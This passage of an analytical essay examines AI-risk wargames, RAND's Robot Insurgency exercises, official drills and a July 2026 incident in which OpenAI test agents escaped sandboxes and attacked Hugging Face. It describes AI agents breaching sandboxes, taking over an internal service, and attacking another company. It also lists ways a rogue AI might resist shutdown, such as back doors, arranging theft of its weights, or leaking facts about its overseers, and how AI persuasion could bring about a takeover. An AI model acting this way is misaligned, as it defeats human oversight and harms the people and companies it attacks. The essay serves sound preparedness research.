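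China could try to raise *q* by finding evidence that the AI was dangerous. This was difficult in the second game because the AI sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway, and they missed the problem. A lead in safety research would have helped China most by producing a demonstration that American officials believed.

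Alternatively, China could make racing less attractive. If it reduced the United States' expected share from 90 to 60 per cent, the United States would give up as much as 43 per cent even with *q* at 5 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.95). In the game, China put all its resources into closing the compute gap but had too little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pushing harder for a deal early on, although he agreed that its position was rough. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence. If a round stands for three months, China had three rounds, or about an hour and a half of play, to build data centres, alarm the United States and negotiate a treaty.

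Bolder play could easily backfire. In the second game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. Taiwan then mattered even more, because each month of its chip production was a larger fraction of what remained. If a month's output had equalled 4 per cent of the world's compute, for instance, destroying three quarters of that compute would have raised the figure to 16 per cent. A government that attacks data centres to gain time may give everyone a stronger motive to fight over the chip factories needed to replace them.

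The comparison is only suggestive, because there was one game of each kind, the dice may have produced AIs with different goals, and different people may have played the main roles. The first game also assumed the hardest part, an American president who wants to stop. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a plan much like the one in that game, with a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It puts the chance of something like this happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

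Their plan tries to give the weaker side leverage. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or each could build them where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either government could then punish a rival that broke the agreement instead of relying on goodwill. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, the United States would give up less by moving first than the players in these games probably assumed.

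### Whether to switch off the other AIs

Krueger thinks the Washington players may have made their position worse by trying to unplug every AI. They shut down the systems in known data centres, but the rogue AI was in hiding and kept running. Before the shutdown, it might have been one of thousands of capable systems, and some of the others could have searched networks for it, repaired the software flaws it was using or checked its messages for manipulation. Afterwards, humans had to find an AI smarter than themselves without help from any other AI.

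This argument holds only if at least some of the other AIs are trustworthy. Copies of the escaped model, or AIs trained by the same methods, may share its goals or switch sides when it contacts them. Krueger recognises this and does not conclude that people should leave everything running. He doubts that an AI limited to simple, predictable orders could keep up with an opponent that has no such limits, but he is uneasy about handing a whole war to AIs to win it. He also discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that AIs that share human values could use any strategy available to a rogue one, so the side with more resources should usually win. The assumption is reassuring only if someone has already worked out how to give AIs those values.

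In the game with the American-led pause, the humans won by pausing work on more powerful AI, which is different from turning off every existing system. If a pause takes effect before an AI escapes, there is no rogue AI to track down and little need for defenders. Governments can also keep using weaker models, and *AI 2040* relies on this, with separately trained AIs that watch one another. The game therefore supports acting sooner. It does not count against Krueger's argument, which applies after an escape, because it does not show that a complete shutdown would work then. He says elsewhere that once a rogue AI is loose, people must track down or contain every copy.

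The "Optimal China" game suggests that other AIs are not much of a defence by default either. The public had access to the most advanced models during one phase, but this made little difference to the result. The five biggest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90 per cent of the compute, money and access to powerful people. Copies working for the largest American company made up about a fifth of all the AIs at first and more than half at one point. Thousands of well-meaning AIs on small budgets could raise the alarm but do little else. One participant thought the public's AIs might have mattered if there had been a pause.

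A more selective shutdown looks better than either extreme. Governments could turn off the suspect model and everything derived from it, and keep older or separately trained systems to help with the search. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team similarly asks to freeze Agent-4 and bring back the weaker Agent-3, but Agent-3 has its own faults and is not clever enough to supervise its successor. Rival governments would also have to agree on which AIs to spare, and each would probably nominate its own. It would be useful to make players negotiate this, because a government could easily present an attempt to keep its lead as a contribution to the common defence.

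### Playing something smarter than any person

Adler acknowledged that the role is difficult because he is "not actually a superintelligence". This matters less in the early rounds, when the AI is not yet far more capable than people. By the later rounds, the AI should be making plans that no one at the table could devise and running thousands of copies of itself at once, but the person playing it has the same half-hour as everyone else.

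People playing the AI can miss strategies that a real one might use, as an exchange about *AI 2027* shows. In one ending, the company's committee restrains Agent-4. A critic asked why the AI had not protected itself beforehand, and suggested that it could have hidden a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights in what looked like an ordinary theft, or leaked embarrassing facts about the people who wanted to stop it. One of the scenario's writers replied that the first two might be riskier for the AI than they looked, but called the objection the best the team had received. The writer also admitted that none of this had happened in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. If the AI in these games never tries to escape through a rival country, that is therefore very weak evidence that a real one would not.

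Facilitators can make up for an AI player's weak plans by letting them succeed. For example, the player says that the AI persuades the president, and the facilitator decides how well an AI with superhuman charm would do. In "Optimal China" the AIs took over largely through persuasion. Past a certain level of AI ability, everyone who mattered had to have an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited every disagreement between humans. The player who described the game believes that persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous, because people under its influence would rewrite the rules it obeys, but was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

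A small change in such rulings can decide a game. Suppose the AI gets three attempts to win over a president. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the AI succeeds at least once in about 27 per cent of games (1 − 0.9³). If each has a 60 per cent chance, it does so in about 94 per cent. Nobody has data on which figure a facilitator should use, and the facilitator has little time to decide. Another participant wished that the game could respond realistically to creative strategies, instead of depending on quick rulings by a busy facilitator.

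Weak plans make the AI look less dangerous than it would be, while generous rulings on hacking or persuasion make it look more dangerous, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A human defeat is more convincing if the AI won with an ordinary plan that any competent hacker could carry out than if the facilitator declared that it had persuaded everyone. A human victory may only mean that the person playing the AI was outmatched. This is less of a concern for the American-led pause, provided that it began early, because a person can reasonably portray an AI that is not yet superhuman. The final rounds of any of these games are much less reliable.

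Several people can play the AI together. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a 2026 post by a game designer, describes a test in Berkeley of D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, with about 40 players and a three-person AI team. Players still could not tell whether the team represented a superintelligence or human criminals using powerful models. This confusion is serious in a game about responding to a rogue AI, because the two threats call for different coalitions. Players also had no fixed limit on their resources. China could declare a cyberattack, and OpenAI could declare a new model, if the facilitator allowed it. The United States and China were at war early in the game.

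In a new version, the designer would have the AI players start as spectators and gain secret abilities as companies release better models, until almost nothing can stop them. This would better convey how a danger can grow unnoticed, but the rules would make late responses fail, so the game could no longer test whether they do. A reader of the post suggested letting an online audience play the AI, since a crowd could think of more plans than the people in the room and pursue many at once. The players would still be human, but a crowd would at least find back doors that one tired player overlooks.

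The AI Futures Project has sought a developer for an online edition in which language models would play the other characters, and eventually aims to reach millions of players. A reader of its appeal, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, asked for a write-up of how the exercise works, complaining that *AI 2027* contained very little about the mechanics. An online game would have to put many of the rules into software. It could also record every move, so researchers could change one ruling about persuasion, rerun the game and see whether the humans still lose.

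## Crisis meetings of simulated US officials

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is narrower than the games described so far, in which rival governments or companies can respond to one another's moves. It covers the first week or so of a crisis inside one government, when officials may not yet know that an AI has escaped. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommend a response to the US president. Smith and colleagues describe four two-hour runs that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025.

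Exercises in this format are much older than those about rogue AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, earlier "Day After" exercises dealt mostly with nuclear proliferation. Between January and June 1995, RAND ran one about attacks on information systems during a conflict with Iran six times, revising it along the way. Smith and colleagues also made small changes between runs. Such changes help when the aim is to find good questions, but they make the runs slightly harder to compare.

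### An attack without a known attacker

In the first turn, players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents were responsible. By then the agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

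RAND sets the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and politics have hardly changed. A player acting as the Treasury secretary represents that department's interests, but does not have to imitate any real secretary and can depart from its position. The results are therefore closer to expert advice than to a forecast of how a particular cabinet would behave.

Each run had a different group of players. In this table, "principals" are very senior officials. Both principals and staff may be current or former members of the government.

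| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. The third run consisted mainly of junior analysts. Agreement between those two groups is more informative than agreement between two groups of RAND staff would be.

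All four groups probably took AI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies with national security responsibilities, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or RAND's AI experts. A real Principals Committee might include several members who thought the idea of a rogue AI absurd, and the others would have to persuade them before anyone could discuss a joint response.

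Smith and colleagues base their findings on notes of the discussions, not on votes. They often say whether a point came up in one run, two runs or all four, but not how many players disagreed.

### Why the response depended on the culprit

In every run, players debated who was most likely to have carried out the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop Beijing from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

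The players saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on a problem inside both countries' networks. The order matters too, because an offer of help will sound less sincere a week after a military mobilisation, even if the Americans have changed their minds.

They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Some of these steps would still be disruptive. Isolating a data centre could interrupt hospital records or bank payments, and its operators would want the government to explain why it had chosen their site.

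Uncertainty can make officials either hesitant or aggressive, depending on what they are unsure about. In a set of cyber crisis games described in a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. RAND's players said that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. A rogue AI could easily create both kinds of uncertainty, leaving officials unsure whom to act against but convinced that they had to act soon.

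Besides whether an AI was responsible, players wanted to know who had made or owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory by mistake, the two countries would need to cooperate, but Washington might still blame Beijing for letting them out. If the agents came from an American company, Chinese officials would blame the United States for the same reason, and the US government might be tempted to delay admitting where they came from.

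RAND's players receive a definite and correct answer after a week, whereas real officials may receive a wrong one. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The AI had misled people without intending to start a conflict. In a real Robot Insurgency, officials would also have to consider that the attacking agents might have planted evidence against China or compromised the systems analysts were using to examine it.

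### How sure officials would need to be

The players' dilemma can be written as a simple decision. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and officials must choose now between mobilising against China and cooperating with it. Let *A* be the amount that cooperating saves, compared with mobilising, if the AI is rogue. Let *B* be the amount that cooperating costs, again compared with mobilising, if China is the attacker. If *p* is the probability that the AI is rogue, cooperation has an expected benefit of *pA* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. It is the better choice when

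*pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

All the numbers here are invented. If *A* is 60 and *B* is 40, the threshold is 40 per cent, so officials who think there is a 45 per cent chance of a rogue AI should cooperate, even though they think China is more likely to be guilty. If they believe an AI left to spread would do enough damage to raise *A* to 360, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

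Two officials can therefore agree about the evidence and still recommend opposite responses. If both put the chance of a rogue AI at 25 per cent, the one with the 40 per cent threshold will want to mobilise and the one with the 10 per cent threshold will want to cooperate. Better forensic work might not end their argument unless it was almost conclusive. They would also have to discuss how bad each mistake would be, which depends partly on what the AI can do.

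Adding terrorists as a third suspect strengthens the case for cooperating with China, because the players wanted China's help in that case too. Suppose the probabilities are 50 per cent for China, 30 per cent for a rogue AI and 20 per cent for terrorists, and that cooperating against terrorists saves 20. With *A* at 60 and *B* at 40, cooperation has an expected gain of 22 (0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and an expected loss of 20 (0.5 × 40). Cooperation is slightly better even though China is the most likely culprit, so a committee that treated China's guilt as certain would choose the wrong option.

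Officials can also wait for better evidence. In the earlier example with two suspects, *A* is 60, *B* is 40 and the chance of a rogue AI is 30 per cent. Mobilising is the better immediate choice, but it still has an expected loss of 18 (0.3 × 60) because the AI may be rogue. Certain attribution would avoid that loss, so it is worth waiting for only if the loss from delay is less than 18. If attribution takes a week, officials should wait if each day of delay adds a loss of 2 (14 in total), but act without it if each day adds 3 (21 in total). No-regret steps reduce the damage done in the meantime.

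RAND's scenario always reveals after a week that a rogue AI is responsible, so it does not measure how long real officials would wait for an answer. The research team wrote the scenario to emphasise loss of control, so any group that suspected China in the first turn was wrong. Some players may have guessed that an AI was responsible because they had been invited to an exercise about advanced AI.

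### What the players wanted from China

After learning that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a back channel before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already understand the danger and could coordinate. They also wanted plans for quick diplomacy with other countries, because they doubted that anyone could arrange it from scratch in the time available.

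This is the clearest support for a coalition in any of the exercises that involved US officials, and it came from groups with quite different backgrounds. But the players had just been told as a certain fact that a dangerous AI was spreading through the world's infrastructure. Almost any plan to contain it would require China's help, so it would have been more surprising if they had refused to ask.

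A back channel would also have to keep working during the attack. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the global telecommunications system. If the channel used ordinary networks, the agents might be able to read, block or forge messages. The two governments would need to have agreed in advance on a way to confirm that they were really talking to each other.

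The players still distrusted China. They were strongly concerned that China and other states would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for flexible ways to deter them while the United States was busy with the cyberattack. The request is reasonable, but it partly brings back the conflict from the first turn, because Beijing may see ships that Washington sends to discourage an invasion of Taiwan as preparations for war.

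The threshold can show when deterrence helps. So far it has been based on China accepting an offer to cooperate. If China accepts with probability *r*, and a refused offer leaves the United States no worse off against the AI than mobilising would have, the expected saving falls from *A* to *rA* and the threshold becomes *B*/(*rA* + *B*). The table keeps *A* at 60.

| Cost of cooperating if China is the attacker (*B*) | China certain to accept | 50% chance of accepting | 25% chance of accepting |
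|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 40 | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| 120 | 67% | 80% | 89% |

If *B* is 40 and China is certain to accept, the United States should cooperate at a probability of 40 per cent or more. If deterrence makes a Chinese attack less damaging and so reduces *B* to 20, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. But if the same deployments alarm Beijing so much that its chance of accepting drops to 25 per cent, the threshold rises to 57 per cent, and deterrence has made cooperation harder to justify. Quiet measures, such as better protection for military communications, are less likely to alarm Beijing than a fleet. A back channel could also make acceptance more likely and let Washington explain what the ships were for.

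### Shutting down machines they did not control

In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure from the attack. They doubted that the government could do this. They did not know which systems were most exposed, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own and operate much of the equipment, and some robots may come from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines, since the agents might disable a software switch. In two runs, players worried about the security and civil rights problems of putting such switches into so many products.

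In the Washington game that Krueger described, players agreed to an international shutdown and completed it in a few months. RAND's players were more pessimistic, and many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had already spread so far. That is partly because the scenario has the agents all over the world within a week. But the players' practical objections would also apply to a slower AI, since officials would still need to know which machines to turn off and have the authority to make their owners comply.

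All four groups also wanted to attack the agents, though they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. The stronger options would be extremely risky in another country without its government's consent, because an American strike on agents in a Chinese data centre, for example, would also be an attack on China.

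Other requests could make a partner suspicious. Players thought it would be valuable to capture and study copies of the AI, perhaps with help from AI companies, but each government might suspect the other of planning to keep and use them. In every run, some players also wanted to continue developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis. This could be the best way to fight the agents, but it would also let the United States advance its own AI while asking China to shut systems down, and Chinese officials would probably notice.

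Players in two runs discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that civilians could wreck equipment the government needed for the recovery. The committee would have to settle this quickly, because frightened people might start destroying machines before it advised them.

### The same format with other threats

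Robot Insurgency is a small part of RAND's series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 participant-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Girven says the games aim to improve preparedness rather than predict events. RAND's reports mostly list questions and missing capabilities instead of counting players' decisions.

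Players disagreed more when no AI had escaped. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already built AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those more concerned about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

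In Two Moonshots, each player had to judge how dangerous the AI was, while in Robot Insurgency the facilitator decided this for them. The comparison suggests, only tentatively because the scenarios differ in many other ways, that agreement about the danger affects Americans' willingness to cooperate with China more than their general attitudes to China do. If this is right, rivals may find it much easier to agree after an obvious disaster than before one, when an agreement would help most.

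Rivalry can continue even when the danger is known. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. All of them have reason to stop the disease, but the same technology could give each of them a weapon. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular groups that might misuse them, and what should count as grounds for escalation. Like players in RAND's other exercises, they most wanted to know sooner what was happening, and their top request was for better biological surveillance and early warning.

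RAND has also run these exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to carry out cyberattacks. People remained in control of the attacks, so the model was not rogue, but the officials faced some of the same obstacles as the Americans. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They concluded that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and disagreed about whether to share intelligence widely, even with potential adversaries.

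The European scenario also gave ministers a motive for silence, because acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that they had supported a dangerous product and accepting the economic cost of turning against a national champion. They also depended on the developer for information about the product's risks. A government whose favoured company had lost control of an AI would face similar pressure, and while it protected the company, other countries might blame the wrong culprit.

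*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines results from 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. Players feared that AI could disrupt the economy and society faster than the government could respond with its existing tools. It covers only an economic crisis and a scenario for business and civil society. Because it leaves out Robot Insurgency, it does not show whether later groups would also want to cooperate with China against a rogue AI.

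### An incident at a laboratory, with someone playing China

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that kept the uncertainty RAND removes in the second turn of its own exercise. The simulation took place in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They later saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and learned that China might have achieved AGI.

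The signs of foreign interference could mean that another state had caused the incident, or that it was spying on a laboratory that had already lost control by itself. A possible Chinese breakthrough would make US officials more anxious to keep American research going, just when they might need to stop the laboratory's work. Participants had to check the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and work out how to contain the AI while the situation kept changing.

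Some participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China. In principle, this lets an exercise test how a rival responds to an offer of cooperation, as well as whether anyone is willing to make one. But the institute did not report whether the American and Chinese players shared evidence or reached an agreement. It concluded that existing ways of responding to crises may be unsuited to the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of these events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. RAND's players had also complained that the United States had no plan, although they were more hopeful about writing one.

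### Washington without Beijing

Since nobody plays China in Robot Insurgency, no one can ask the Americans for something in return, accuse them of lying, or agree and then cheat. The four runs therefore show that these American players were willing to cooperate, but not that cooperation would happen. The exercise gives some idea of how players think about *A* and *B* in the threshold calculation, but no evidence about *r*, the chance that China accepts.

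The scenario includes similar attacks around the world, so Chinese officials might also be trying to work out who caused deaths in Shanghai while the Americans debate the ones in Los Angeles. They would have an obvious suspect in the United States, particularly if the agents ran on American models. Even if both governments eventually decided that an AI was responsible, they might do so a week apart, and a sincere offer from Washington could fail because Beijing was still mobilising against the United States.

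A rival's behaviour is also useful evidence. Suppose American officials put the chance of a rogue AI at 30 per cent, with China as the only other suspect, and ask Beijing to open the records of its affected networks. If an innocent China would agree 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent of the time, agreement raises the chance of a rogue AI to about 56 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.32), which is above the 40 per cent threshold in the earlier example. A denial would be almost no evidence, because China would deny the attack either way. In RAND's exercise, players cannot learn anything in this way and have to wait for the facilitator to tell them who was responsible.

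RAND also had nobody playing the companies. Its players expected companies to shut down robots, analyse the agents and supply information from affected networks, and nobody could refuse on a company's behalf. In Intelligence Rising, players running American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. A real company might fear lawsuits, want to protect its trade secrets, or insist that another company's model had caused the attack. A two-hour discussion among officials can easily make companies seem more obedient than they are.

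The committee's choices also have few consequences. RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that recommends a forceful response to China in the first turn does not face Chinese retaliation in the second. At the end, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their earlier advice, which may teach them to be careful. But they can still ask for China's help without first repairing the damage their advice would have done.

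*Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, shows how an active opponent can adapt to the players' choices. Members of Congress played the US government against an AI agent that the think tank had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets and won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other side. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports. The Americans protected major transport hubs but had to accept gaps in their defences. The agent then kept attacking ports but also went after the software and computer services that shipping companies rely on.

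That exercise was about a Chinese attack during a crisis over Taiwan, and its agent was built to exploit weaknesses, so it cannot stand in for a government deciding whether to trust an offer. A better exercise on a rogue AI would put an American and a Chinese committee in separate rooms and give each different evidence about the same attack. Each committee would have secrets to protect and could demand concessions, refuse, or promise a shutdown without carrying it out. The organisers would also need people who know how Chinese officials make decisions, or the Chinese committee's decisions would mostly reflect American guesses about China.

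Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players better-protected infrastructure or a way to attribute the attack quickly. Four runs are too few to establish whether rapid attribution leads American officials to approach Beijing sooner, but comparing enough groups with and without it could show this.

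## Official drills and the AI agent attack of July 2026

RAND's players played the part of the government. Real agencies and AI companies also hold drills, which can change their actual procedures, but the organisers publish less about what happened. In most official drills with a public scenario, people direct the attack. In July 2026, however, about 700 agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. The response to that attack can be compared with the exercises' assumptions.

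### What governments and companies have rehearsed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first simulation of an AI attack, a four-hour exercise, in June 2024. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services among the participants, alongside the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. CISA kept the simulated incident secret, which is normal for such exercises, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that an incident could mean danger to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. He did not mention an AI that attacks others without instructions.

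One aim was to give AI companies and government responders a common vocabulary. CISA then drafted a playbook on how companies, agencies and international partners should work together after an AI security incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested the draft with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The playbook came out in 2025. This is a good use of an exercise because participants can find a missing phone number or an unclear duty without predicting how a rogue AI would behave.

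The US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on 27 April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes the scenario as an Indo-Pacific crisis with continuous cyberattacks. Participants discussed using AI agents for defence, including ways to lure and manipulate hostile agents. Those methods might also work on agents that nobody controls, but the exercise was about a conflict between states. A congressional exercise was also about a conflict between states, with China as the adversary. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked an American company.

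In the European cabinet exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, the attackers were criminals. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints, so anybody could download and run it. Shamir and colleagues write that this removed the leverage officials had in the first turn, when they could at least put pressure on a developer.

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the simulation that most closely matched the July 2026 attack. It was set around a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and was run again that June. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the two exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what current models can do. The July attack bore this out, but many security specialists would have reached such a general conclusion without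 an exercise.

Not all drills since the attack have been about rogue AI. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia ran Crossed Swords from 2 to 6 November 2026, and *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the exercise added AI agents to training for offensive cyber operations, so the agents were the participants' tools.

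*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are also privately gaming out what would follow a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. A swarm of rogue agents is one possible cause. The planning concentrates on the political reaction, mainly on educating members of Congress before they write new laws. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not report whether the companies have rehearsed asking a competitor for help.

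A British minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Listing a scenario helps officials decide what to rehearse, but it doesn't show that they have rehearsed it. Another minister, asked how departments coordinate their preparations for such a scenario, pointed to research by the UK's AI Security Institute (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

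### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

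OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a research organisation, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. By its count, about 700 of these agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but no other payment, and it could redact their report.

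Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the timeline below relies on the companies' own accounts, mainly the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
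| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, says it has told law enforcement, and does not know who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data is affected |
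| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible |

OpenAI first stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and described it in public. Accounts of the first contact between the companies differ slightly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.

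It is also not entirely clear what ended the attack. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access, but many of them had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. If they had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a larger attack on the Monday morning.

### An AI attack with an unknown owner

The players that Smith and colleagues describe learn all at once who attacked them, but in July Hugging Face found out in two stages. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that within days the company knew an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. It did not know which model the agents used, and it reasonably supposed that a person had sent them, describing an attacker who had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or chosen an open-weight model.

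Evidence from the victim's computers could show how the agents moved and how fast. The best evidence that nobody had ordered the attack was in OpenAI's records of the test and of the agents' reasoning. A developer may often be the only one able to tell a rogue AI from a foreign attack carried out with AI. If the developer is in a rival country, that country's government would have to volunteer such records, and the victim's government would have to believe them.

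The companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and one exchange of technical details solved a problem that had been open for a week. The contact on 17 July had not solved it because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

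Playbooks like CISA's help a company that knows it has something to report, but OpenAI did not know that it did. An exercise could reproduce this problem by giving two teams matching clues without telling either team that the other has them. Most exercises instead give everyone the same briefing.

The exchange was also easier than it would be between rival states, where a government asking another to cancel stolen passwords would first have to admit that it had them. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, whose chief executive soon said he saw "no malicious intent", as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

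### Where the time went

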